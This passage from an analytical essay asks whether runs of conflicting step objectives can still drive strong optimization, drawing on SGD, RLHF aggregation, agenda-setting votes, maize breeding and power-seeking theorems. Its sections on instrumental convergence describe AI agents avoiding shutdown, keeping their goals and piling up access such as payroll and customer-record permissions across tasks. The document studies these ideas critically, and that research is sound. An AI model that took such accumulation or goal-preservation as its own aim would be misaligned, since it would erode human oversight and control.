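Drift can occur even when no step favors a direction. Codling and colleagues describe cells that are equally likely to move in any direction but move less often in some places. These cells gather where they move least often. Similarly, an agent that makes big changes to a program while its tests are failing, and small ones once they pass, might end up with passing tests even if it chose each change at random.

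#### Changes that can't be undone

Lock-in is the failure that most weakens the case for needing a shared objective. An unbiased random walk on a line is certain to reach any given point eventually. It has roughly a 32% chance of reaching a point 100 steps above its start within 10,000 steps, and a 92% chance within a million. The walk usually moves away again afterward, but if reaching that point means someone deletes the only backup, a single visit causes a permanent loss. A shared objective still greatly affects the timing. With a 10% lean toward the point, the walk gets there in about 1,000 steps, while a 10% lean away reduces the chance of ever reaching it to about two in a billion.

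A ratchet, which keeps every upward step and blocks every downward one, has an even larger effect. With a ratchet, 10,000 tosses of a fair coin end about 5,000 steps up. The choices are uncorrelated, and the direction comes entirely from which changes last.

A series of steps may also lock in a failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the agent's working memory filling up. Agreement between the earlier steps of such a run is a poor guide to how far it will get.

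## Do conflicting objectives cancel, compromise or lead anywhere?

Most objectives push in a direction that depends on the current state, unlike the steps of a random walk. Someone who wants a room at 20 degrees turns the heating up when it is cold and down when it is hot. When step objectives have targets like this, conflict between them can settle into a stable compromise. When a majority vote decides each step, conflict can lead almost anywhere, including to places that every voter dislikes. Both results concern net progress rather than departure.

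### Two targets

Suppose a system's state is a point (x, y), and its step objective alternates between two targets, (10, 50) and (−10, 50). The targets disagree about x and agree about y. Each step is mild, covering only a tenth of the distance to the current target. From a start at (100, 0), the system moves as follows:

| Steps taken | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 91 | 5 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 9.5 |
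| 10 | 34.5 | 32.6 |
| 20 | 11.7 | 43.9 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| 100 | −0.5 | 50.0 |

At first the objectives barely disagree, because both targets are far to the left. The first two steps have a correlation of 0.996. By the hundredth step, neighbouring steps point in almost exactly opposite directions, and from then on x swings between 0.53 and −0.53. (From −0.53, a tenth of the way to 10 is a move of 1.05, which ends at 0.53. The next step undoes it.)

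For any point, the average of its squared distances to the two targets equals its squared distance to their midpoint, (0, 50), plus 100. So the run as a whole strongly optimizes an average objective, even though no step used the midpoint as its target. This compromise differs from cancelling because it brings x near zero from any start, whereas fixed pushes of one unit left and one unit right would have left x at 100, where it started.

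The compromise depends on the steps being mild. If each step covered half the distance to its target, x would swing between 3.3 and −3.3, and if each went the whole way, x would jump between 10 and −10. With steps of a hundredth of the distance, x swings only between 0.05 and −0.05. Milder steps therefore optimize the average more slowly but more accurately.

The step objectives did share something, as someone who thinks strong optimization needs a shared objective could fairly point out. They pushed y in the same direction throughout, and x too until it came between the two targets. But once x is between −10 and 10, they always push it in opposite directions, and this opposition holds x near zero.

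### A new objective for every batch of data

Developers rely on the same effect when they train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. Each step slightly adjusts the network to reduce its error on a small batch of training data. The next batch provides a different objective, which may require the opposite adjustment. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that a single step may make the network worse on the data as a whole. But if the steps improve the network on average, its average error can still approach the minimum.

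The survey illustrates this with many bowl-shaped objectives whose lowest points are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Far to the left, a step that lowers any one of them goes right. Near the middle, in a "region of confusion", a step may well go the wrong way, and progress slows. The survey also compares stochastic gradient descent with a method that uses all the data for every step, on a standard text-classification dataset. Stochastic gradient descent reduced the error much faster for the first pass or two through the data, then slowed drastically. It was faster at first because it takes far more steps for the same amount of computation, and rough steps are good enough far from the goal.

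*Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2015) covers the case where the objectives take turns in a fixed order. With a constant step size, the system typically ends up oscillating around a solution, and the size of the oscillation is roughly proportional to the step size, as in the two-target example.

Random order is noisier. If a coin toss picks the target each time, x still averages zero, but with a step size of 0.1 its standard deviation is 2.3. The standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the step size, so steps a hundred times smaller reduce it about tenfold, to 0.22. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) gives this square-root rule as typical for smooth, bowl-shaped objectives.

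The wobble disappears completely only if the steps shrink as the run goes on. Robbins and Monro (1951) worked out how fast in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. One of their problems was to find the dose at which a given share of subjects, say half, respond, when each trial shows only whether one subject responded. The experimenter lowers the dose a little after each response and raises it a little after each failure. The results constantly contradict one another, but Robbins and Monro proved that the dose converges on the right value if the step sizes shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These sizes add up to infinity, so the dose can reach that value from any starting point, and their squares have a finite sum, so the noise dies away.

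If the two-target example uses the same schedule, x is the average of all the targets so far. After 10,000 coin tosses, x is typically about 0.1 from zero. A long run of contradictory steps can therefore find a point very precisely, provided each objective keeps coming up in the same proportion wherever the system is.

### Which compromise?

A compromise between objectives can differ from the plain average of their targets. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) shows that with a constant step size, stochastic gradient descent oscillates exactly around the optimum if the objectives are quadratic, like squared distances. For other objectives, the centre of the oscillation can be off by an amount proportional to the step size.

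How strongly each objective can pull makes a much larger difference. Suppose three targets on a line, at 0, 0 and 90, come up equally often. If each step covers the same small fraction of the distance to its target, the system settles around 30, the mean. If each step has the same tiny length, the system settles around 0, the median, because two of the three targets are there and steps toward the third are no longer for its being far away.

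Human feedback on language models is closer to the second case. Annotators usually compare two answers and mark the better one, without recording how much better it is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on these comparisons and use its score as the proxy when they train the language model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators disagree, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

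For example, suppose 51% of annotators rank four answers in the order A, C, D, B, and the other 49% rank them B, C, D, A. The shares of comparisons that each answer wins are:

| Answer | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| C | 67% |
| A | 51% |
| B | 49% |
| D | 33% |

Training will push the language model toward C, which no annotator ranks first and which loses to A in a direct comparison. C wins only because everyone prefers it to D. Without D, A would win with 51% to C's 50%. The larger group could also get its favourite by pretending to prefer D to C, which would lower C to just under 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have this incentive to misreport whenever the method combines their answers by Borda count.

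The rule can also favour a small gain for most people over a large gain for a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which severely harms the few who need it. If 80% of users are well off, an answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, however much it would help the rest. Borda count matches the average benefit in some cases, such as when the disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

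They also tested a real conflict, using a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
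| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a range of scores for each answer, and the researchers used the low end. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. This nearly halved the jailbreak rate with a small loss of helpfulness, which suggests that the ordinary compromise was a poor one for jailbreaks.

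Once the reward model is trained, its score is a single fixed objective, and the language model's later training optimizes that score at every step. Disagreement between annotators changes the objective but does not weaken the optimization.

### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

Majority votes can also combine conflicting objectives one step at a time. Ann, Ben and Cath start with $33 each. They vote on a series of proposals, and each supports any that would give them more than they have now.

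| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cath | Votes in favour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 33 | | 99 |
| First | 40 | 40 | 0 | Ann, Ben | 80 |
| Second | 45 | 0 | 10 | Ann, Cath | 55 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 11 | Ben, Cath | 12 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and all three people end up worse off than they began. Each person gains a little from the two votes they win and loses far more from the one they lose. If the moves are treated as pushes, every pair is negatively correlated, between −0.14 and −0.40. Yet each move reduces the sum of everyone's gains and losses, so a rule based on that sum would have rejected all three.

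Conflicting votes can also come from performance measures. A program that accepts any change that improves two of its three measures could decline in the same way on all three.

The votes can also lead to outcomes other than ruin. From (0, 1, 11), all three people would vote to go back to $33 each, which completes a cycle. They would also all vote for (85, 2, 12), which leaves Ann with $85 of the original $99. If Ann wrote the proposals, she could plan this sequence from the start, including the third proposal, which she votes against. The votes have no overall direction of their own, but Ann could give them one by choosing what people vote on.

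### McKelvey's theorem and the agenda setter

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to any other. In his model, policies are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as the level of tax and the level of defence spending, and each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. The result holds unless some policy beats or ties with every other, which is very rare. Palfrey, in *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, notes that the proof amounts to a recipe that a clever agenda setter could follow to get a committee to any outcome.

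*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) uses geometry to explain how majority votes can move policy away from the centre of the voters. If the number of voters is odd and a line has no more than half of their ideal points on either side, a majority of those points are on the line or across it from the current policy. Those voters prefer any point between the policy and its mirror image in the line to the policy itself. If all such lines cross at a single point, every successful proposal moves policy closer to that point. If they don't, there is always a line with the policy and the centre of the voters on the same side. The mirror image is then further from the centre than the policy is, so a majority will vote to move outward, and will do so again at the next step.

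For this to work, the agenda setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as they like, however far apart. The voters must care about tiny differences and judge each proposal as if it were the last. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the theorem to voters with almost any smoothly varying preferences, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. An agenda can then reach virtually any point, even one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

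Agenda control partly supports both answers to the main question. The direction still comes from a consistent objective, which fits the view that strong optimization needs one. But that objective belongs to the person choosing the proposals, and someone who examined only the step objectives would find three people who disagree. In an AI system, a program that generates possible actions could play the agenda setter's role if a separate program chose between them. A single agent with circular preferences could also be steered this way.

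### Does foresight help?

Voters who can see where a series of proposals is heading might refuse to start. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show that this often fails. They use an example with four policies and three voters:

| | Preferences, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
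| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

The current policy is z, and there are three rounds. The agenda setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes. The result is w, although all three voters prefer z.

The voters foresee this but can't stop it. If they reject y in the first round, the setter will use the two remaining rounds to move from z to y and then to x. So the first vote is in effect a choice between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. All the voters would like to stay at z, but they can't choose that in any single vote.

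Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the agenda setter always gets their favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is one that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. This condition holds whenever people are dividing money, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule. It also almost always holds in the standard model with three or more policy dimensions. The setter doesn't need to commit to the proposals in advance. An older result by Shepsle and Weingast is less favourable to the setter because it assumes the agenda is fixed before voting, so the setter can't respond to the votes.

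The setter's power depends heavily on having a deadline. Other researchers have found that the setter has much less power if people can always reopen the decision. A setter therefore prefers a moderate number of rounds to an unlimited number.

### Why real committees rarely go round in circles

Legislatures don't seem to wander through every possible policy. LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011) recounts that the economist Gordon Tullock raised this objection, observing that laws tend to stay unchanged long after they pass. Kenneth Shepsle gave the most influential answer, arguing that political institutions produce the stability. Rules about who may propose what, and when, remove most of the comparisons that a cycle would need.

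Even a simple rule can greatly limit where a series of votes ends up. Under normal parliamentary procedure in Britain and America, the last vote is between the existing policy and whatever has survived the earlier votes, so any change must beat the existing policy directly. With $99 to divide, Ann could still get $65 by offering Ben $34 and Cath nothing, but she couldn't get $85.

The geometry also limits the setter. Feld and colleagues use the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line of the kind described above. If its radius is r, a single vote can't move the policy more than 2r further from the centre, but one or two votes can move it to any point closer to the centre. They expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of the voters. If it is, reaching an extreme outcome takes a very long agenda, with proposals that swing from one side of the space to the other.

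A rule that limits the size of each change is particularly effective. Feld and colleagues give figures for r = 1 and a limit of 6 units per vote. From a distance of 2, a vote can move the policy up to 2 units outward, but from 10 it can move it only 0.58, and from 30 only 0.2. These figures follow from a simple formula. If s is the longest move allowed, each vote can add at most 2rs to the squared distance from the centre, so k votes starting from the centre can get no further than

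√(2rsk).

For r = 1 and s = 6, reaching a distance of 100 takes at least 834 votes. Without the limit on each step, the 2r rule would allow it in 50. With the limit, even a perfectly consistent agenda setter can only increase the distance in proportion to the square root of the number of steps at most, the same rate as a random walk. Feld and colleagues suspect that in two dimensions such a limit eventually blocks all outward movement, though they didn't try to prove it.

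If nobody steers the proposals, the policy tends to stay near the centre even without these rules. In *Limiting distributions for continuous state Markov voting models*, Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1981) pick each new policy at random from those that beat the current one. When voters' preferences depend on distance from their ideal policies and the yolk is small, the policy is near the centre most of the time. Cycles through the whole space still exist, but a random series of proposals is unlikely to follow one far.

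### What decides between the three outcomes

Conflicting steps cancel if they are fixed pushes in opposite directions, leaving the system roughly where it was. If the steps respond to the system's position by pulling it toward different targets, it reaches a compromise, as long as the steps are small and each objective comes up in the same proportion wherever the system is. Under those conditions, the average step goes downhill on the average objective. A path that only goes downhill can't return to its starting point, so apart from small oscillations there is no cycle to exploit.

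Majority voting doesn't meet the second condition, because the objectives that affect the outcome differ from one proposal to the next. For example, Ann's wishes help decide the first vote but make no difference to the third. No single average objective describes the whole run, and the policy can return to where it started. Borda count avoids this by giving every option a numerical score before anyone chooses, because three scores can't form a cycle in which each is higher than the next.

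Choosing the order of the steps matters less when every step moves toward a target. In the two-target example, someone who chose which target came next could hold x near any value between −10 and 10, but could never move it out of that range once it was inside. A voter, by contrast, will accept a proposal on the far side of their ideal point as long as it is slightly closer than the current policy. An agenda setter can therefore move policy out of the region between the voters' ideal points, though much more slowly if each proposal has to stay close to the last.

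## Can different goals still push the same way?

People with very different goals often start by acquiring the same things. A hospital, an army and an opera company all need money, staff and a building. If instrumental goals like these are common enough, a series of choices could make net progress toward acquiring general-purpose resources even though the objectives behind each choice have nothing else in common.

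The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this idea to AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later made it famous as "instrumental convergence". Gallow reports in *Instrumental Divergence* that both argue we should expect a machine to want to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and gather resources, even if we know nothing about its final goals. Bostrom adds better technology to the list. On this view, even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to take unlimited resources and remove people who might interfere.

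The list includes keeping one's present goals, so Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind many possible agents, each keeping its own goal. The argument needs extra assumptions to cover a single agent whose goal keeps changing.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the idea into mathematics. They treat a goal as a reward R for each state of the world, and define the power of a state s as

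POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. So a state has a lot of power if a skilled agent starting there does well on most goals.

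In one of their examples, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never come back. Past the entrance, each room has two spots. In the right room the agent can stay on either spot, but in the left room it can stay on only one and has to step off the other at once. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the exits compare as follows:

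| Exit | POWER, for a very patient agent | Share of goals that favour it, very patient agent | Share of goals that favour it, agent that looks one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 24% | 33% |
| Left room | 0.58 | 29% | 33% |
| Right room | 0.67 | 47% | 33% |

Shutdown offers one random number, which averages 1/2, while the right room offers the better of two, which averages 2/3. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares one random number per exit, so it has no reason to prefer the exit with more options behind it.

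The theorem holds however the rewards are drawn. The numbers in any reward function can be rearranged among the states in many ways. Turner and colleagues prove that, if one branch contains a copy of everything in the other, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger branch as the smaller one. They also prove that, for patient agents and any given resting place, most rearrangements favour ending up somewhere else. Models of a task usually represent shutdown as a single inescapable state, so most goals favour avoiding it.

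Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most goals. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so counting rearrangements of a reward function does not give the probability that a real system has a dangerous goal.

### Agents that don't maximize

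*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to mild optimization. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a maximizer survives in four of them. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 survives for certain in two of the six and half the time in the other four, so it also survives two times in three on average.

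Any rule that looks only at the values must choose each of the three outcomes equally often across all rearrangements of those values. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller, at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This holds for agents that maximize, minimize or take the best of a few random options, and for quantilizers whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability.

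Making an agent milder doesn't remove the tendency. But a quantilizer with q = 1, which doesn't optimize at all, also survives two times in three. Averaged over goals, selection adds nothing to what the uniform base distribution already contained. If the base distribution instead comes from human behaviour, the quantilizer's guarantee keeps takeovers rare in any single choice, whatever the goal, because ordinary people very rarely take over companies.

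The result is worrying mainly because the agent chooses an outcome and then finds the steps that lead there. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. They also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has five possible opening moves. If four of them are fatal, an agent whose goal assigns random values to the opening moves picks a fatal one four times in five. An agent whose goal concerns the state of the game a thousand steps later usually picks the safe one, because nearly all the states it could aim for can be reached only through that move. Instrumental convergence therefore does not apply to a series of step objectives that each concern only the current step.

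### When one agent keeps changing its goal

Looking ahead isn't enough if the agent expects a different goal to guide its later choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees and allows any ranking of final outcomes, so its analysis is more general than one based on rewards for states. But it values each branch by assuming that the agent's later choices will serve its current goal.

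A small example shows how much depends on this. An agent can take outcome A now, or wait and later choose among B, C and D. With a fixed goal, it waits unless A is its favourite, so three quarters of randomly drawn goals favour waiting. Now suppose the agent knows that an unrelated goal will make the later choice. From its present point of view, waiting will bring it B, C or D at random. Their average value is as likely to be below A's as above it, so only half of goals favour waiting. If the goal survives with probability s, and the values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour waiting is

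1/2 + s/4.

The agent's bias toward keeping its options open is proportional to the chance that its present goal will be the one to use them.

An agent that doesn't expect its goal to change keeps the full bias. Gallow describes a game in which a different prize is on offer each day, and the agent can either take it and stop or wait for the next. With 100 prizes and a fixed random goal, the agent has a 90% chance of still waiting after ten days. The chance is also 90% if it gets a new random goal every morning but always expects to keep it. If it knows that each goal will last only a day, it has a 50% chance of stopping each day, and its chance of still waiting after ten days falls to about 0.1%.

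This is good evidence that a shared final goal isn't always necessary. If a developer gives an agent a new task every hour without telling it that more changes are coming, the agent might protect its options nearly as well as one with a single permanent task. But it would still pursue each hourly task as though that task were permanent.

#### Spending and undoing

Even if every goal values resources, they accumulate only if later goals leave enough of them unspent. Suppose a fund grows by 1% at each step, except when half of it is spent on the current goal. The fund grows in the long run only if this happens less than about once every 70 steps. If instead each saving step adds a fixed amount, and everything is spent at one step in ten, the fund averages about nine steps' worth of savings, no matter how many steps there are.

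An agent with a fixed goal also uses up resources, but it can plan for what that goal will need. An agent that pursues a series of unrelated goals has no such plan, and under any one goal it can waste what it saved under the others. The problem is worse for irreversible choices. If 1% of random goals favour shutdown, an agent with a fixed random goal has a 99% chance of never choosing it. An agent that draws a new random goal each day and can shut down at any time has only a 37% chance of still running after 100 days, even if it expects each goal to last.

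Unlike money, knowledge isn't used up when someone applies it, and a password still works after the task it was needed for. An office agent might get access to the payroll for one task and to the customer records for another, and keep both because no later task requires giving them up. After a few hundred tasks it could have far more access than any single task needed, much as the ratchet turned coin tosses into steady progress on the random walk. This is probably the strongest practical argument that power can accumulate under varied objectives, because it requires only that access is easier to gain than to lose.

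It would also matter if agents tended to stop their own goals from changing. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can keep its present desires and pick freely between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it pick the first prize. If the possible outcomes have independent random values from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. But *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that changes its goal has not thereby failed to pursue its goals rationally, so rationality alone doesn't require keeping them. If real agents do have a bias toward keeping their desires, they may make their own objectives consistent, and the choices that add up would then share an objective.

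### Do the counts predict anything?

Gallow's main objection is that useful things aren't always worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would mean giving up too much of what they want. Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two actions in a single decision. They are still biased toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's desires, and, in sequences of decisions, toward actions that lead to more choices later.

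Having more choices later doesn't always mean having more safety or resources. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it gets the same choice again if it survives. Most plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random goals that picks a whole plan in advance will probably play. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would give an agent more choices, since other people force many decisions on it. These points seriously weaken the argument that agents would seize control to keep their options open. They do less to weaken the idea that agents collect reusable tools and access, which are often easy to get.

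Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. Suppose the single shutdown state in the three-exit example is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, so the number of states is little help in predicting what it will do.

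Thorstad also argues that a rearranged goal may not be one the agent could easily have had. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of rearranged values that favour crime, but doesn't make the helper more likely to commit one. The same goes for an agent whose training has taught it what people value.

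Turner has since come to a similar view, that counts of possible goals provide almost no evidence about what training will produce. For example, researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most other sums wrong, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems. It succeeded, because training favours some functions heavily over others. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted that a network trained with a reward doesn't necessarily end up pursuing that reward.

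Defenders have answered parts of this. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in a real but limited sense. It is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goal, so the idea predicts little in those cases. It predicts more for agents that have a good chance of near-total power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't use probabilities over goals, but concedes that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to make a prediction without its size. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, which is even harder to give when the goal won't last.

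The objections to counting possible goals seem right, but with a run of real tasks we can look directly at which means the tasks share. If a developer's next thousand tasks are to fix programs, book travel and answer customers, many will need the same accounts and computers. A few shared means, each useful for a large part of the work, could push the run in one direction even if the space of all possible goals had no such tendency.

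### A filter instead of a goal

Competition can push a group of agents in one direction even when none of them values growth. Suppose firms have many different aims, but those holding 1% of all capital happen to reinvest enough to grow by 10% a year, while the rest grow by 2%. The fast growers hold half of the capital after 61 years and 95% after 100. Competition increases their share whether their owners are saving for cathedrals, yachts or medical research.

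In 2021, Andrew Critch, a co-author of the power-seeking theorem, described processes of this kind as "robust agent-agnostic processes", because they lead to much the same outcome even with different agents. In one of Critch's scenarios, automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to live. No company has to intend this, because any company that slows down loses business to the ones that don't.

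*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe, even without hostile machines or a sudden leap in ability. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, so ensuring that no AI system pursues an openly hostile goal might not prevent it. Turner has given up on counting arguments but still worries about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions.

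*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh, noting that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside the gradual loss of human power. Another objection is that owners, customers and voters would notice things going badly and use the same AI systems to coordinate a response. Whether that works depends on how quickly those who hold back lose out to competitors. Laws can also change what competition rewards. A tax on rapid expansion or a ban on certain practices would weaken the filter in a way that appealing to the firms' goals could not.

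Competition also requires habits to persist, though not final goals. Firms have to keep their habits, or pass them on to firms that copy them, long enough for the fast growers to multiply. If every firm picked its investment policy afresh each year, the fast policy would govern only about 1% of the capital in any year, and the total would grow by about 2.1% a year forever. The filter also has to keep favoring the same habits. If good years for fast growers alternated with equally bad ones, their share would rise and fall with no lasting change, as with the gene variants in the mountain monkeyflowers.

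Competition is a strong counterexample to the idea that agents must share an objective, but a weaker one to the idea that strong optimization needs consistency somewhere. The firms pursue unrelated goals, while selection among them favours growth every year. Similarly, in majority voting, the voters disagreed and the agenda setter supplied the direction. But competition doesn't need a planner, so there may be no one to persuade or stop.

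### Pulling the rope sideways

The economist Robin Hanson compares politics to a tug-of-war. Two large teams pull on a rope, and most of their effort cancels. Someone who joins a team changes little, since the other side pulls back. But policy has many dimensions, and a person who pulls the rope sideways may move it a long way, because neither team is resisting in that direction.

Conflicting step objectives can do the same thing by accident. Suppose two teams take turns moving a policy one unit. Each move goes 0.995 units toward that team's end of the axis they disagree about, and 0.1 units sideways, in the same direction for both teams. Neighbouring moves are almost exactly opposed, with a correlation of −0.98. After 10,000 moves, the policy is back where it started on that axis, but 1,000 units away to the side. The average correlation over all pairs of moves is about 0.01, because moves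 by the same team match perfectly. This is well above the 1/r threshold for a run of this length.

Choices made for different goals can still push in the same direction if the same means would serve each goal. A house buyer whose preference alternates between red and blue makes no progress on colour, but would find a bigger budget useful every day. A shared mistake can have the same effect. Two reviewers might disagree about whether an AI system should be bolder or more careful, but both find long answers more convincing. The system's answers would then get longer with every round of feedback. Developers who rotate between proxies can have the same problem if the proxies share an error.

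When a system's objectives conflict, it will usually drift little on the issue they disagree about, and people are already watching that issue. Larger drift may occur in something no objective mentions, such as the system's budget, its permissions or the length of its answers. A developer can limit these directly without settling the disagreement.

However, agents with different goals can pursue the same resources without conflict only while there is enough for everyone. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Both could be satisfied if everything were a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, the agents become rivals for it. A single agent that alternated between the two goals could use the same power station for both, while two separate agents might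 spend much of their effort fighting over it.

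## What happens when the target of selection is switched?

Plant breeders, field biologists and programmers have all studied populations in which selection favoured first one thing and then another. Selection in each generation is usually mild, because many individuals reproduce and few of them are close to the best possible. A long series of generations is therefore a fair model of a long series of mild choices. If the new target is the opposite of the old one, selection tends to reverse its earlier effects. But switching between targets that share parts can get a population to a hard goal sooner than selecting for that goal throughout. These findings are mostly about net progress, though the maize experiment also provides evidence about departure.

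### A century of maize breeding

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins, at the University of Illinois, began breeding maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, and others continued the work for more than a century. They bred four strains from a single variety, for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. According to Dudley's *From Means to QTL* (2007), the breeders kept about one ear in five for most of the experiment, which is only 2.3 bits of selection per generation. The figures below for 1896 and 1947 come from *Illinois chemical strains*, a note on the experiment, and the later ones come from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*.

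| Strain | 1896 | 1947 | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% oil | 13.5% | 20% |
| Low oil | 4.7% oil | 0.8% | 1% |
| High protein | 10.9% protein | 19.2% | 32% |
| Low protein | 10.9% protein | 5.1% | 4% |

Dudley gives a lower figure for the high-protein strain, 26.9% in generation 99, from trials of several generations grown side by side. By the 61st generation, the strains' averages were outside the range of any unselected maize. So a series of very mild choices with a consistent objective produced strong optimization in both senses.

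In 1948, after 48 generations, the breeders split a new line off each strain and selected it in the opposite direction to find out whether the strains had run out of genetic variation. After two generations, three of the four reversed lines seemed to be moving in the new direction, while the one bred upward from low oil had made little progress. By about the twentieth generation, all four had changed significantly in the new direction, which showed that the strains still had genetic variation. Seven generations into the reversal of the high-oil strain, the breeders turned some of it back toward high oil, and this "switchback" line also responded. The review *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* says both low strains responded rapidly to reversal, which fits the early results for protein better than those for oil.

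Reversal worked because each trait depends on many genes with small effects. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil strains, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. With so many genes involved, 48 generations of selection can make the favoured variants much more common without eliminating all the others. Selection in the opposite direction can then make those remaining variants common again.

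A maize line bred for more oil for 48 generations and then for less oil for 48 goes through as much selection as a line bred for more oil for 96, about 223 bits in either case. The reversed line should end up much closer to ordinary maize in its oil content, but not in every other respect, because reversing the selection doesn't undo inbreeding. By the 70th generation, the main strains were all highly inbred, with coefficients above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is complete inbreeding.

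Traits the breeders weren't selecting for also changed. Over the first 70 generations, protein rose from 10.9% to about 15% in both the high-oil and low-oil strains, though some of this may have come from changes in growing conditions rather than selection. Between roughly the 65th and 100th generations, starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6% in the high-oil strain and from 32.7% to 23.4% in the high-protein strain. This loss is easier to explain, because a kernel with more oil or protein has less room for anything else. Breeders who alternated between selecting for high oil and high protein would probably keep lowering the starch.

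### Reversals in the wild

Droughts and floods can change which wild animals survive, even though nobody sets a target for them. Grant and Grant's *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* covers two species on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major from the early 1970s to 2001. The Grants measured the birds each year and compared those that survived to the next year with the whole group. In the medium ground finch, selection favoured larger and smaller birds equally often.

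| Trait of the medium ground finch | Years with detectable selection | Net change, 1973 to 2001 |
|---|---|---|
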